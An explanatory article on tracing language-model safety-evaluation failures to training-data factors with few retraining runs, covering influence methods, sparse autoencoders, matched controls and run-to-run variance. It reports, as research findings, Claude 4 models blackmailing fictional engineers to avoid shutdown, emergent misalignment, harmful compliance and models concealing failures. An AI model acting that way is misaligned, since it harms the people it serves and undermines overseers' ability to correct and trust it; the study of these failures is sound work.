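# Attributing a safety evaluation failure to training-data factors with few training runs

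## What does it mean to attribute a safety failure to training data?

Training-data attribution is the study of how the data a machine-learning model learned from shaped its behaviour. Developers use it when a model fails a safety evaluation, a test of how often the model produces responses it should not, and they want to know which part of the data to change. This is hard for a large language model because the data come from many sources, and almost any of them could be at fault. The most direct check is to retrain the model without the suspect part, but this is so expensive that a developer can afford only a few attempts. The statistical methods for learning the most from a few attempts come mainly from experimental design and from work on small image classifiers, while researchers on language-model safety have mostly used other tools.

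Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the AI company Anthropic found that early versions would follow clearly harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. One test set the model up as the backend of a medical advice app that sold sham products, and early versions complied in almost every case. According to the system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic then discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The final model's compliance rate fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. Fortune (2025) reported the company as saying that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem. In the system card, however, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the omission was the sole cause, and that the repair took several changes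 to its fine-tuning methods. It is therefore unclear how much restoring the dataset would have helped by itself.

### Training stages and failure rates

A model of this kind goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses that its developers wrote or selected. In preference training, it learns to produce responses more like those that people or another model judged better in comparisons. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

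A safety failure can originate at any stage of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They began with three possible explanations: training on good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, the behaviour might have generalised from other parts of post-training, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

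A safety evaluation measures how often a model misbehaves. The model responds to a fixed set of prompts, and a person or a second model grades each response as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the share of unsafe responses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used 44 prompts, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The grader, built on the model GPT-4o, applied a threshold, and the researchers replaced incoherent responses with new ones. This grader was stricter than the one in the earlier study that supplied the prompts, so the same model can have different failure rates on the same prompts under the two graders. Any attribution therefore refers to a particular evaluation, including its grader.

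### The counterfactual claim

To attribute a failure to a property of the training data is to make a claim about a model that may not exist: had the property been absent, and had the developer trained the model again, the failure rate would have been lower by a certain amount. A factor is a property that can be present or absent in this way, such as a source, a response style or a type of mislabelled example. A run is one complete training of a model on one version of the data, followed by the safety evaluation. The recipe is the full specification of data and training settings, without the random seed. In these terms:

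effect of a factor = average failure rate with the factor − average failure rate without it

Both sides of the comparison use the same recipe except for the factor, and each average covers repeated runs because two runs of one recipe rarely give exactly the same failure rate. When other factors can also be included or left out, the main effect is the mean difference between the two averages across the other factors' settings. A factor is active if its main effect is not zero.

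*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines influence in general form as E[B(θ′) − B(θ)], where B is the measured behaviour, θ is the actual model, and θ′ is the model that results from a stated change to the data followed by a stated training process. (If the change is a removal, a harmful factor has a negative value here and a positive one in the formula above.) The number has no meaning until the behaviour, the change and the training process are specified. Li and colleagues write about single training examples. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, applies the same idea to a group of data by comparing a model trained on everything with one trained on everything except that group. Many factors are groups like this, although for some the relevant change is to rewrite data rather than delete it.

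Finding text in the training data that resembles the bad output is a different and weaker result. In a harmless example from OpenAI, models starting with GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with those words. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Models then wrote about goblins in responses that later became fine-tuning data. OpenAI thinks these examples strengthened the habit, so they were probably a cause too, but a text search could not have shown how much they contributed or that a reward signal had led to them.

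Matching text is still sometimes very good evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4 referred to "Jones Foods", a company from the fictional scenarios in one of Anthropic's papers, and about 150,000 transcripts from that paper were in the pretraining data. It is hard to think of another source for the name. Most safety failures don't contain such distinctive text, however. When a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the advice doesn't show which training documents led to it.

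Naming a few influential examples is also not enough. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, includes training data with corrupted facts, such as Italy changed to Canada. To check a method's ranking, it removes the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrains, and the model then gives the false answers less often. This check suits a fact learned from a handful of examples. A safety failure may come from thousands of examples that share a property. Removing any ten of them would then have little effect, and the developer needs to know the shared property.

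The scores behind such rankings can also measure something other than what the question above asks for. Of the methods that Li and colleagues compare, only leave-one-out retraining removes an example and trains again. Feature similarity, gradient scores and influence functions (calculus-based estimates of how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more) all correspond to small adjustments of an existing model. Li and colleagues tested how much this difference matters on a simple clothing-image classifier, small enough to compute the quantities accurately. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings, and the ranking that corresponds to influence functions was almost uncorrelated with the one from a single gradient step. Two methods can therefore disagree even when neither has any approximation error.

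### Why one finished model cannot settle it

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard notation from causal statistics to the stages of model training. Let Y(1) be the outcome if a stage took place and Y(0) the outcome if it did not. The effect of the stage is Y(1) − Y(0), but we can observe only one of the two values from a finished model. The same is true of a data factor. Testing the existing model on a million more prompts would measure its failure rate very precisely but would give no information about a model trained without the factor.

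The missing value has to come from another training run or from an assumption. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used training runs, though these were shorter and further fine-tuned existing models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their test scenarios. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined an unethical shortcut reduced this only to 15%, while fine-tuning on a version in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. The runs support the part of that conclusion about missing data, since they show what happens when a developer adds it. The evidence against the two rival explanations is less direct, because it comes from alignment continuing to improve during reinforcement learning rather than from a run without the suspected data.

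Full retrainings are scarce mainly because of cost, which Li and colleagues describe as often prohibitive for large language models. Time is also short. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the source of the goblin habit, and the model was released with it.

### When the model produces its own training data

Attribution is more complicated in reinforcement learning because the model generates some of the data it later learns from. A model trained without a given factor will write different responses, receive different scores and therefore learn from different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes how the altered model would turn out if it learned from the same later data, which Rege calls replay, from how it would turn out if it acted again and collected new data. The two results are the same when the dataset is fixed.

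Rege uses a two-round bandit problem, in which a learner chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward, to prove that the effect under replay and the effect with new data can have opposite signs. Suppose the learner tries the worse option and gets nothing. Under replay this trial looks harmful, because the final policy would have been better had the learner given it less weight. But the trial also pushed the learner towards the better option in the next round. With new data, a learner that gave it less weight would have explored less efficiently and ended up worse. Rege also proves that even complete knowledge of how the learner would respond to every possible fixed record does not in general reveal the effect with new data. When the learning rate is small and the learner keeps some chance of picking either option, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of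 the learning rate.

These theorems cover single events in very small problems and don't show how large the gap is for a language model, but they do bear on what a run has to include. If reinforcement learning follows the stage where a factor enters, the developer has to repeat the reinforcement learning with newly generated responses, since reusing the old ones would answer the replay question. The goblins spread this way, from a reward into model-written text and then into fine-tuning data, and OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered the data.

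### Emergent misalignment as a test case

The safety failure that researchers have studied most in this connection is emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure code as the answers and the model began to give malicious responses to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists follow-up work with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models. The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned responses from 0 to 40.7%. It is also uneven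 from one evaluation question to the next, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

It is useful for studying attribution because the cause is known in advance. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 user queries in each of several domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously incorrect or subtly incorrect answers. They fine-tuned three models with different random seeds on each version. Training on incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct ones did not. This comparison applies the formula above to a single factor, with and without it. Rewarding incorrect answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect.

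This setting is easier than a real investigation, though, because the harmful data fill the whole fine-tuning set in the basic experiments. Wang and colleagues found that in mixtures, the outcome depends on the fraction of incorrect data. With natural, human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A method that finds the cause in this setting may still miss a weak factor in a large mixture.

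### Coefficients, standard errors and p-values

Suppose a developer tests one factor with eight runs. The four runs without it give failure rates of 2, 5, 6 and 11%, and the four with it give 8, 9, 14 and 17%. (The numbers are invented.) Linear regression fits the equation

failure rate = a + b × x

where x is 0 if the factor is absent and 1 if it is present. The number b is the regression coefficient, and with a single on/off factor it equals the difference between the two averages: 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points.

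Another eight runs would give a somewhat different b, and the standard error measures how much b typically varies between such experiments. Within each group, the rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 2.8 points.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the factor had no effect. A standard t-test gives about 0.08. Researchers often require a value below 0.05 to call an effect established, so eight runs on a single factor would leave this effect in doubt, even though the factor appears to have doubled the failure rate. The p-value is not the probability that the factor has no effect, which would also depend on how plausible an effect was before the runs.

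### A worked example

The following hypothetical example, used with the same numbers from here on, shows how much harder attribution gets with many candidate factors. A developer's model has an average failure rate of 28%. The team lists 40 candidate factors, all present in the training recipe. Without any of them, the average rate would be 4%. Three active factors account for the 24-point difference: A adds 10 percentage points, B adds 8 and C adds 6. The other 37 have no effect. The team doesn't know which factors are active or how many there are. Failure rates across repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the budget covers 24 runs.

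Forty on/off factors allow 2⁴⁰ versions of the data, roughly a trillion. Testing the factors one at a time, with four runs for each and four shared runs for comparison, would take 164 runs. Using one run per factor and one shared run for comparison would still take 41, and each difference would have a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of factor C.

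## Where do the candidate factors come from, and how is each one switched on or off?

Retraining can attribute the failure only to factors the team has listed. If the true cause is missing from the list, its examples stay in the data for every run, and its effect is included in the failure rate measured with all listed factors off. In the worked example, that rate would have been 14% instead of 4% if the team had overlooked factor A. A rate well above what the team expected therefore suggests that the list is incomplete, although the excess could also come from pretraining if the runs repeat only the later stages.

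A model may also fail an evaluation because a dataset was missing from its training. Anthropic left a fine-tuning dataset out of early versions of Claude Opus 4, and searching the data those versions were trained on could not have revealed the omission. Comparing their training recipe with that of an earlier model that passed the evaluation could have, so this comparison is a sensible place to start. The factor here is the omission, and putting the dataset back switches it off.

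### Ways of making the list

The easiest candidate factors to obtain come from metadata, the records developers keep of where each example came from, which model wrote it and which stage of training used it. A developer can sometimes switch off such a factor just by leaving out a file. But a source usually mixes many kinds of example, so a developer who has traced the failure to one source still has to work out what is wrong with it. Surface measures, such as the length of a response or the number of tables and emojis, are almost as easy to obtain because a text search can count them, but they describe the form of a response and miss most of its content.

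With clustering, nobody has to name the properties in advance. An embedding model converts each document into a series of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers, and an algorithm uses these to group the documents. The developer has little control over what counts as similar, though, so the groups may reflect topic when the failure depends on tone.

A sparse autoencoder offers more control. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) internally as a long vector of numbers, its activation. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this vector x as a longer vector a, and then tries to recover x from a:

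a = σ(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ is close to x, while a penalty keeps most entries of a at zero. Many entries then each respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries features.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to describe datasets. Their autoencoder has 65,536 features and takes as input the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, which need not be the model under investigation. A language model labels each feature after comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. One pass over a dataset then shows which of the labelled properties each document has. In a test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones.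 The features revealed the combinations, while a language model asked to look for correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In the fine-tuning data of the open model Tülu 3, the method uncovered a quirk that the model had learned, which was to write "I hope it is correct" in response to maths prompts in a certain format.

The set of features also has gaps. Only 61,521 of the entries had labels, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire, the company that supplied the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. This hardly matters for most text analysis, but the missing features could include the candidates needed to investigate a safety failure.

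Finally, a language model can propose the candidates. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to read a dataset and predict how another model fine-tuned on it would behave on unrelated prompts. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and must point to a concrete property of the data. This can identify factors for which an autoencoder may have no feature, such as a shared assumption about the world. However, when Jiang and colleagues compared the outputs of different models, hypotheses from language models cost two to eight times as much as those from autoencoder features and tended to be broader, for example "flawed reasoning" rather than "asking clarifying question".

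### From preference data to a testable hypothesis

Each example in a preference dataset contains a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, so researchers can compare the two to see how they differ. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for Dolci, a public dataset, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

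They first ran a sparse autoencoder over every prompt and both responses. For each pair they recorded which features were active in the prompt and how much more active each feature was in the chosen response than in the rejected one. They then grouped features that tend to vary together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. For each combination of a prompt group and a response group, they calculated

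Δ = average chosen-minus-rejected difference on prompts of that kind − the same average on all other prompts

A large positive Δ gives a hypothesis of the form "on prompts of this kind, training will make responses of that kind more common". The condition on the prompt is important for safety because, without it, a finding that chosen responses contain more refusals could mean that the data reward refusing dangerous requests, which is good, or refusing harmless ones, which isn't.

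A second version starts from the response features and looks for the parts of the dataset in which the chosen responses favour them. Its predictions matched the changes in the trained model's responses with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). The version that starts from prompts reached 0.58, partly because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. The method can therefore predict what training will change, but the comparison included no model trained without the examples, so it didn't test whether removing them would prevent the change.

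Bhalla and colleagues turned hypotheses into four kinds of intervention. Filtering removes examples or individual tokens. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default. Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training, with much the same aim. The researchers tested these methods on traits they had planted in 5% of the data, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. The methods reduced the traits substantially, although token filtering worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

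With the real problems in Dolci the results were more mixed:

- **Compliance with harmful requests.** The search had found chosen responses that complied with unsafe requests, and four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters did refuse harmful requests less often after DPO. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently restored these refusals without adding refusals of harmless requests.
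- **Formatting.** The researchers targeted bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables one at a time. Reducing one usually reduced the others as well. Interventions that used autoencoder features spilled over less, but they also had a weaker overall effect.
- **Habits tied to certain prompts.** There were four of these, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects. The best intervention reduced each of them on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links.

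Another habit was writing questionable fan fiction. The researchers filtered matching examples out of the preference data, but DPO still strengthened the habit somewhat. They then found a much larger group of such examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which may explain the increase. A factor that covers only one training stage may therefore appear harmless because another stage contains the same material.

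Of the four interventions, only filtering removes the factor from the data. The others keep the examples and change how the model learns from them. They may fix the failure well, but the size of the improvement doesn't measure how much the factor contributed to it. Reward shaping, for instance, can increase refusals beyond anything the data would have produced.

### Why a feature that accompanies a failure need not cause it

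Most of these methods find properties that correlate with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why a correlation is not enough to predict the effect of changing the property. They studied features inside trained models. Researchers often select features whose activity rises and falls with some behaviour, then switch them off in the hope of changing that behaviour.

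In the simplest example from Guo and colleagues, two quantities x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the observed data, and the output depends only on x₂. A regression of the output on x₁ fits perfectly with a coefficient of 1, but changing x₁ alone doesn't affect the output. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because x₁ and x₂ would still never differ. Guo and colleagues prove a general version for a broad class of models. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the observed data never vary, those data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

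The problem also occurs in practice. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the feature that a standard discovery method had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the broader results are consistent with it. Across four models, a regression on a feature's activity predicted the correct sign of the effect for only 17 to 35% of the features that had any effect when switched off. Predictions from the model's gradients had the correct sign for 91 to 97%. Part of the reason is that the regression used only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

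These experiments changed activations, not training data, but the x₁ and x₂ argument applies to both. If every response with bad medical advice in a dataset is also cheerful, both properties will correlate equally well with the failure, and only runs trained on data with one property but not the other can separate their effects. Discovery methods are therefore useful for proposing factors, but evidence that a factor caused the failure has to come from switching it off.

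### Four ways to switch a factor off

There is more than one way to do this, and each answers a different question.

| Change to the examples | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Delete them | What if the developer had never collected them? |
| Replace them with matched ones | What if the same prompts had come with good responses? |
| Correct their labels | What if the graders had not made these mistakes? |
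| Lower their weight | What if the examples had counted for less? |

Deleting the examples that carry a factor is the easiest way to switch it off, but it can also change the dataset's size and mix of topics. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples, of which 2,000 are about medicine, and 1,000 of those contain bad advice. Deleting the bad advice leaves 9,000 examples. The share about medicine falls from 20% to 11%, and a single pass through the data has 10% fewer training steps. If the failure rate drops, any of these changes could be responsible. Adding 1,000 examples on other subjects would restore the dataset's size, but only 10% of it would be about medicine. Replacing the bad answers with good answers to the same questions preserves both the size and the mix of topics.

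The side effects of deletion grow with the number of factors. If each of the 40 factors in the worked example covered 2% of the data without overlap, switching all of them off by deletion would remove 80% of the dataset. Dataset size would then differ greatly between runs, and the team could mistake its effect for an effect of the factors. In the worked example, the team therefore switches a factor off by replacing its examples with matched harmless ones.

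Correcting labels applies when the text is fine but the judgement attached to it is wrong. In a preference pair, the correction swaps the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping should have a larger effect than deleting the pair, because it trains the model towards the right response as well as removing the wrong signal. *SAFER* (2025) used both operations on preference data. It scored each pair with 32 safety-related autoencoder features, then swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to damage the data and discarded the lowest-scoring pairs to clean it. Because the two operations were applied to different pairs, the results can't isolate the effect of choosing one over the other.

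*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) avoids this problem by applying every change to the same 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples. In separate training runs of a small OLMo 2 model, it deletes these examples, doubles their weight or replaces their responses with refusals. Differences between those runs then reflect what was done to the examples rather than which examples were chosen.

A weight multiplies an example's contribution to the training loss. A weight of zero is equivalent to deleting the example, and training with weights between zero and one shows how the failure rate changes with the weight. Halving the weight may not have half the effect of removal, so a developer can't just double the measured effect to estimate what removal would do.

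### Matched control datasets

The largest set of matched replacements in this area comes from research on emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets they also trained on a control with the same prompts and well-behaved answers. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts from outside the training domain. For each one they calculated

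shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 4% to 28%, for example, gives 0.24/0.96 = 0.25.

The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. Fine-tuning on these subjects and prompts is therefore harmless by itself, and the bad answers account for the misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the result for a single model and dataset could partly reflect chance, but chance matters much less in an average over about a hundred pairs.

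The 13th dataset, insecure code, is not closely matched to its control, which consists of secure code and shares less than 5% of its prompts. Training on this supposedly harmless control produced a shift of 0.275 in one model, Ministral-3-14B, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. Some of this model's misbehaviour after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code in general.

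Even a well-matched replacement has an effect of its own. For deception, the harmful datasets produced a shift of 0.429 and the controls one of −0.114, so the good answers made the models less deceptive than before. This benefit accounts for about a fifth of the 0.543 difference between the two shifts. A developer who wants to know what the bad answers added to the original model needs the 0.429 figure, while one deciding whether to rewrite the answers needs the difference.

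The choice of replacement also determines which property the comparison tests. Insecure code has a second control, in which the user asks for the same insecure code for an explicitly educational purpose. Replacing the insecure code with secure code tests the effect of the security flaw, while replacing it with the educational version tests the effect of having no legitimate reason for the flaw.

### How many factors, and how broad?

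A longer list of candidate factors is less likely to miss the true cause, but somebody has to write and check a replacement set for every factor on it. A longer list also raises the chance that a harmless factor happens to match the results. An experiment with 24 runs can't include tens of thousands of autoencoder features, so the team has to shorten the list first. As one quick filter, Bhalla and colleagues split the dataset in half and kept a hypothesis only if the difference between chosen and rejected responses had the same sign in both halves. Merging features that describe the same behaviour shortens the list further.

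Merging different kinds of data into one factor can hide their separate effects. Suppose one source contains careless medical advice that raises the failure rate by 10 points and careful advice that lowers it by 6. As a single factor, the source adds only 4 points, and the team may miss it. If the team does notice and removes the whole source, it also loses the careful advice.

Factors that are too narrow cause the opposite problem. An autoencoder may have separate features for bold text in different formats, so switching one off leaves the rest in place. Narrow factors also have smaller effects. Factor B in the worked example adds 8 points. If it is present in 12 of the 24 runs and nothing else varies, its estimated effect has a standard error of 4 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 1.6 points, so the effect is nearly five times its standard error. If the team had split B into four factors that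 add 2 points each, each effect would be only 1.2 times its standard error, and the team would probably miss all four.

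## How much does a safety score change when the data stay the same?

Every standard error in the worked example depends on an assumed standard deviation of 4 percentage points between identical runs. For one safety-related behaviour, measured values range from about 5 to 35 points across models and tasks. A developer who doesn't know the value for their own recipe can't tell whether a lower failure rate came from a change to the data or from variation between runs.

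### Twenty runs of one recipe

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied failure disclosure, which means a model admitting that it failed to solve a problem. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A program checks the answer, so it is always clear whether the model failed.

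The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that end by reporting failure. They then trained it with 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the problem but not admitting failure. They ran the reinforcement learning 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the prompts and the sampling of responses. The final models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%.

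Disclosure also varied more than the solve rate in other models and on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid:

| Setting | Runs | Range of disclosure | Standard deviation of disclosure | Standard deviation of solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 18.5 points | 4.7 points |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 25.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 34.9 points | 4.4 points |
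| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 28.1 points | 12.2 points |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63% | 23.8 points | 10.6 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 67–81% | 4.7 points | 1.3 points |

The 32B model wasn't fine-tuned on failure reports and got an instruction in the prompt instead, so the instability doesn't depend on that fine-tuning. The last row used PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm. All these runs repeated only the reinforcement learning, and repeating the earlier stages too could add more variation.

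The 20 runs on the same data averaged 62.8%, but a developer who had trained only the run that ended at 25.7% might have searched the data for whatever had taught the model to hide its failures. Developers investigate models that score badly, and a bad score is usually partly bad luck, so the next run will tend to score better even if nothing changes (regression to the mean). If the developer removes a suspect source between the two runs, the removal will appear to have helped. It is therefore worth repeating the original recipe before looking for a cause.

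### How small differences grow

A fixed seed reproduces a run only when the hardware and settings also stay the same. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data order the same and changed only how the GPU divided each batch of 32 responses into smaller groups. This wouldn't affect the result in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Across six ways of dividing the batch, disclosure rates ranged from 18.6% to 84.8% and solve rates from 32.7% to 46.3%. Repeating one configuration gave identical results in all five attempts, but switching to another type of GPU changed disclosure from 78.7% to 20.4%.

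Runs can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, with the same data order but new random sampling of responses. Disclosure at step 300 ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral code phrase instead of disclosure. The median standard deviation within a test was 10 points.

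Feng and colleagues tested whether admissions of failure are unusually unstable by adding the sentence "Thanks for the question." to a random half of the fine-tuning examples. After reinforcement learning, how often the models produced it ranged from 0 to 90% across 20 runs. In a second version, each prompt ended with a marker, A or B, and the examples included the sentence only after A. All 20 runs then followed the rule at least 99.3% of the time. They conclude that a behaviour varies most when training only weakly specifies when it should occur. Many safety failures probably involve such behaviour, because developers tend to be surprised by what they didn't train for directly. A stable score on the trained task is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is stable.

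Some sets of runs varied little. The PPO runs stayed close together, but they also solved fewer problems, so the algorithm may not be the reason. A version of Qwen 1.5B distilled from a stronger reasoning model had a spread of only 7.6 points, and Phi-4 admitted failures at a uniformly high rate. Both results come from three runs, too few to rule out a wide spread.

### Anchoring and its cost

Feng and colleagues also tested a way to make runs more alike, which they call anchoring. During reinforcement learning, they penalized drift from the starting model, but only on well-formed responses that failed to solve the problem.

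In the main setting, anchoring reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points but lowered the solve rate by 6.0 points. The 18.9 figure comes from retesting the original 20 runs. On the shortest-path task, the standard deviation fell to about 30% of its value without anchoring, and the solve rate dropped by 8.3 points. For the 7B model, the standard deviation fell from 28.1 to 9.0 points, and the solve rate rose by 6.9 points. Slower learning explains part of the reduction in the main setting. An earlier checkpoint of the unanchored models, which solved about as many problems as the anchored models, had a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

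Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs a comparison needs by three quarters, which is a reason to anchor every run when investigating a failure, but anchoring also changes the training recipe. In the 7B model, it raised average disclosure from 52% to 84% by the broader of two measures, so anchored runs would have tested a model that behaves very differently from the original. The penalty would probably also weaken the effect of any factor that enters during reinforcement learning, because it limits how far the model can move in response.

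### Seeds in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, so an early difference between two runs can't change the later training examples. Results might therefore vary less between runs. The available evidence is compatible with this, but it concerns other behaviours and other models.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models fulfil substantially more of these requests in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This was the largest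 gap they found, and part of it came from randomness in the evaluation.

When the effect is weaker, the seed can determine whether a study detects it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, repeated this with a second seed, and compared each pair on a ten-point alignment scale. The difference was statistically significant in two models with the first seed, and in those two plus three others with the second. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the difference was 0.99 points with the first seed and 2.06 with the second.

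Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training before misalignment appears, but when to stop also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Two seeds are enough to show that results differ between seeds, but too few to measure the standard deviation.

### Training noise and evaluation noise

A failure rate varies from run to run for two reasons. Training produces a different model each time, and the evaluation measures each model imperfectly because the model samples its responses at random. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

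observed variance = training variance + evaluation variance

Fraser and colleagues measured evaluation noise and the effect of the seed separately. To measure evaluation noise, they tested a single model five times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes responses partly random. The scores varied enough that a lucky or unlucky result could have changed a researcher's conclusion, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. To isolate the effect of the seed, they tested the five separately trained models at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses its most likely next token.

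Suppose the evaluation in the worked example takes one response to each of 500 prompts. For a model with failure rate p, the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/500), which is 2.0 points at 28% and 0.9 at 4%. The noise is smaller if some prompts almost always or almost never cause a failure, because those prompts add little randomness. The observed standard deviation is 4 points, which is a variance of 16. The evaluation contributes at most about 4 of that, so training contributes at least about 12, a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the team could reduce the standard deviation only from 4 points to about 3.5.

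Evaluation noise was also a minor part of the variation in disclosure. Feng and colleagues tested each run on 480 responses, more than half of them failures, so sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points, compared with the 18.5 observed. Removing this noise would still leave more than 18 points. The solve rate, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across runs on a broader set of 100 problems, as expected from evaluation noise alone.

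An error bar calculated over prompts covers only evaluation noise. Suppose the team trains two models with the same recipe and tests each on 10,000 prompts. Each failure rate then has a standard error of less than half a point, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.6 points. But two runs of this recipe typically differ by 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points, which is eight times that standard error. A significance test would therefore find a significant difference about 80% of the time. The difference between the models would be real, even though their training data are identical. Testing on more prompts wouldn't help, because every response would still come from one of the same two models.

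The tests in Schreiber and Goldstein have the same limitation. Each seed has one insecure and one secure run, so a significant result shows only that those two models differ. The evidence that the data caused the difference is that the second seed agreed with the first and the same pattern appeared in other models.

### One model, the recipe's average or the whole distribution

Because the same data can produce quite different models, a developer must decide what the attribution should explain. Someone investigating harm from a released model may want to know why that model failed. Someone planning to retrain should care more about the recipe's average failure rate across runs, since the next model may fail at a different rate from the last. If every release has to stay below a fixed failure rate, the variation between runs also matters.

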